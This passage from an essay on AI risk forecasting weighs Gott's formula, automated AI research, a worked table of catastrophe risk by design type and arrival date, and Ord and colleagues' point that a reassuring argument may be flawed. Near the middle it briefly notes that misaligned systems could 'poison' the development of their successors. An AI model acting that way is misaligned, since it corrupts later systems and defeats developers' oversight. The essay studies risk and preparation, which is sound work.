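The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's reasoning altogether. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argued that it doesn't predict how long something will last, and that "nothing licenses indiscriminate use" of the rule. An earlier critique with the same main title mentions Gott's prediction that he, then aged 46, had a one in three chance of living past 139. Nobody should believe this, because people know how long humans usually live. People also know something about the pace of AI research. For example, 80,000 Hours argues that spending and staff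 can't keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, and a rule based only on age ignores this. Alexander partly agrees. He recommends Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance" but says it is better to understand the process.

The history of AI shows another weakness in Gott's formula. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate networks with several layers from modern deep learning. In 2009, the formula would have given a median wait of 42 more years and only about a 2% chance of a breakthrough within a year. The example benefits from hindsight, but the formula always gives its longest forecast just before a wait ends. Its forecasts also depend on what counts as a breakthrough. Someone who thinks step-by-step reasoning was as important as the LLM would start counting from 2024 and expect to wait only two years.

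Even a good forecast of the next breakthrough wouldn't give the probability that it will lead to general AI. The new idea might not help, or general AI might need two such ideas. An important idea could take effect quickly, though. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says that most of that time went into scaling up, and that companies could now give a promising design enormous computing power almost immediately.

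### Unfamiliar designs that arrive early

AI systems might themselves invent a new design within a few years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, include "novel paradigms in AI" among the advances that automated research could produce. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

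Newer evidence points to an even earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that an AI researcher good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

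That estimate is uncertain. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's central figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable results. Rising scores on such tests show that a company is improving its models faster, which it could do without inventing a new kind of model. As examples of "novel paradigms", Chan and colleagues cite the first reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are LLMs with more RL.

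Some of the obstacles to automated research that Chan and colleagues discuss would probably slow work on a new design more than work on improving LLMs. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at full scale, and researchers have much less experience of scaling a new design. A full training run can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further, but they would have to train most new architectures from scratch. Automated researchers might therefore spend years improving LLMs before replacing them.

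If the obstacles turn out to be small, the year a design arrives will be a poor guide to how unfamiliar it is. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay near recent estimates and no other bottleneck appears. At that speed, research that would otherwise take from 2027 to 2045 would take less than two years. A general AI built in 2030 could then be as unfamiliar as one previously expected in 2045. Its developers would also have had much less time to prepare, although AI could speed up safety research too.

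An AI system that can replace a company's whole research staff may already be close to general AI. If that system is an LLM, the first general AI will have a familiar design, and the system with an unfamiliar design will be its successor. The successor's alignment would then depend partly on the LLM's, because misaligned systems could "poison" the development of the systems that follow them, as Chan and colleagues warn.

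### An example with three kinds of design

The mixture formula from the first section shows how much these weights matter. The figures below are invented. Known alternatives are designs somebody has proposed but nobody has built at full scale, and unknown designs are those nobody has described. The two sets of risks represent two views about which designs are dangerous.

| Kind of design | Share if early | Share if late | Risk on a pessimistic view | Risk on an optimistic view |
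|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM successors | 85% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Known alternatives | 10% | 35% | 40% | 10% |
| Unknown designs | 5% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

On the pessimistic view, the total risk is 23.5% for an early arrival (0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.05 × 50%) and 36% for a late one (0.35 × 20% + 0.35 × 40% + 0.30 × 50%). On the optimistic view, the risk falls from 19% for an early arrival to 16.5% for a late one.

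A late arrival moves 50 percentage points of weight away from LLM successors, 25 to known alternatives and 25 to unknown designs. This raises the risk whenever the average risk of those two kinds is above 20%. On the pessimistic view, known alternatives contribute 5 points of the increase and unknown designs contribute 7.5. Someone who declined to put a number on unknown designs would still have to account for the designs that people have already proposed.

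The split between known alternatives and unknown designs makes little difference. Moving ten points of the late weight from unknown designs to known alternatives would lower the total from 36% to 35%. The share that stays with LLM successors matters more. If they kept 60% in the late case and the other kinds had 20% each, the total would be 30%. Automated research could make an early arrival riskier. If it meant that the late weights applied to an early arrival, the risk in that case would also be 36%, before counting the loss of preparation.

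### When LLMs look very safe

The probability of an unfamiliar design matters most to people who think LLMs are very safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, formalise the earlier point that a reassuring analysis may be wrong. They write X for a catastrophe and A for the argument behind an estimate being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

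An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts this at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

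Ord and colleagues think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that scientific journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a mistake in the calculations. A change of AI design could undermine the theory or the model behind an estimate of alignment difficulty for LLMs, even if every calculation were correct. The estimate could also be wrong about LLMs themselves. If advanced AI arrives late, a change of design is more likely, but the delay gives no reason to think that researchers have misjudged LLMs.

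Suppose researchers lowered the risk for LLM successors from 20% to 0.1%, and the other risks on the pessimistic view stayed the same. The total risk would be 6.6% for an early arrival and 29% for a late one. A late arrival would then be more than four times as risky as an early one, up from about one and a half times. In the early case, LLM successors would still have 85% of the weight but contribute only about 1% of the risk. Further work on LLMs would barely reduce the total, unless it also helped with other designs or made developers less likely to switch.

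The effect is much smaller for people who already think LLMs are dangerous. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument adds little to an estimate that is already moderately high. They give a reason not to rely on a low estimate for LLMs, but their reasoning doesn't show whether unknown designs are generally harder to align than LLMs.

A second argument for safety can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, because, as Ord and colleagues point out, two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either is alone. For unfamiliar designs, the second argument can't depend on the system being an LLM. Limits on what an untrusted system can do might provide such an argument, and so might the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

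### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

Forecasts that give a separate risk for each arrival date seem to offer a quick way to decide how much weight unknown designs deserve. Eli Lifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022) gives such a forecast for AI-caused existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's potential. He called the estimates exploratory.

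| Arrival of general AI | Risk of catastrophe | Probability of arrival then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% |

Lifland's views on timing have changed a lot since then, as his forecast for 2027 shows, but his reasons for expecting the risk to fall are still useful. He thought timing would hardly matter if alignment was easy. If it required hard technical work, a delay would allow more of that work and let more people join the field. A delay might also bring more warning signs and better cooperation, although he worried that the leading developers could be less concerned about the danger by then. These reasons are all about preparation, not about how the later systems would work.

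Lifland's thread prompted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). It has shown a risk of 50% if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99. These figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", so they may not represent the site's forecasters as a group. The question is also not due to resolve until 2125, and forecasters who correctly predict a catastrophe probably would not survive to get credit for it.

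In a newer Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), forecasters estimate the chance that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives. The estimate was 2% in October 2025, but it covers only extinction and doesn't distinguish early from late arrivals. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that he hadn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. He put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. His conclusion that "we need more time" is again about preparation.

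None of these forecasts can show whether later designs are harder to align, because the forecasters let preparation change along with the date. On the logistic scale used earlier, a fall in risk from 65% to 45% means that difficulty minus preparation falls by about 0.8. Lifland's numbers would fit if preparation improved by 0.8 while difficulty stayed the same, or if preparation improved by 2.8 while difficulty rose by 2. Forethought, for example, judged later dates safer overall even though it suspected that later designs would be harder to align.

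The cause of a delay matters too. If general AI arrives late because governments agreed to slow it down, they may also be better at handling it when it comes. A forecast for late arrivals includes that advantage, even though it has nothing to do with the design. To isolate difficulty, researchers would have to describe two designs to forecasters and ask how likely developers would be to fail with each, given the same time, staff and knowledge. Forecasters could compare an LLM with objective-driven AI this way, but their answers about a design nobody can describe would depend on their priors.
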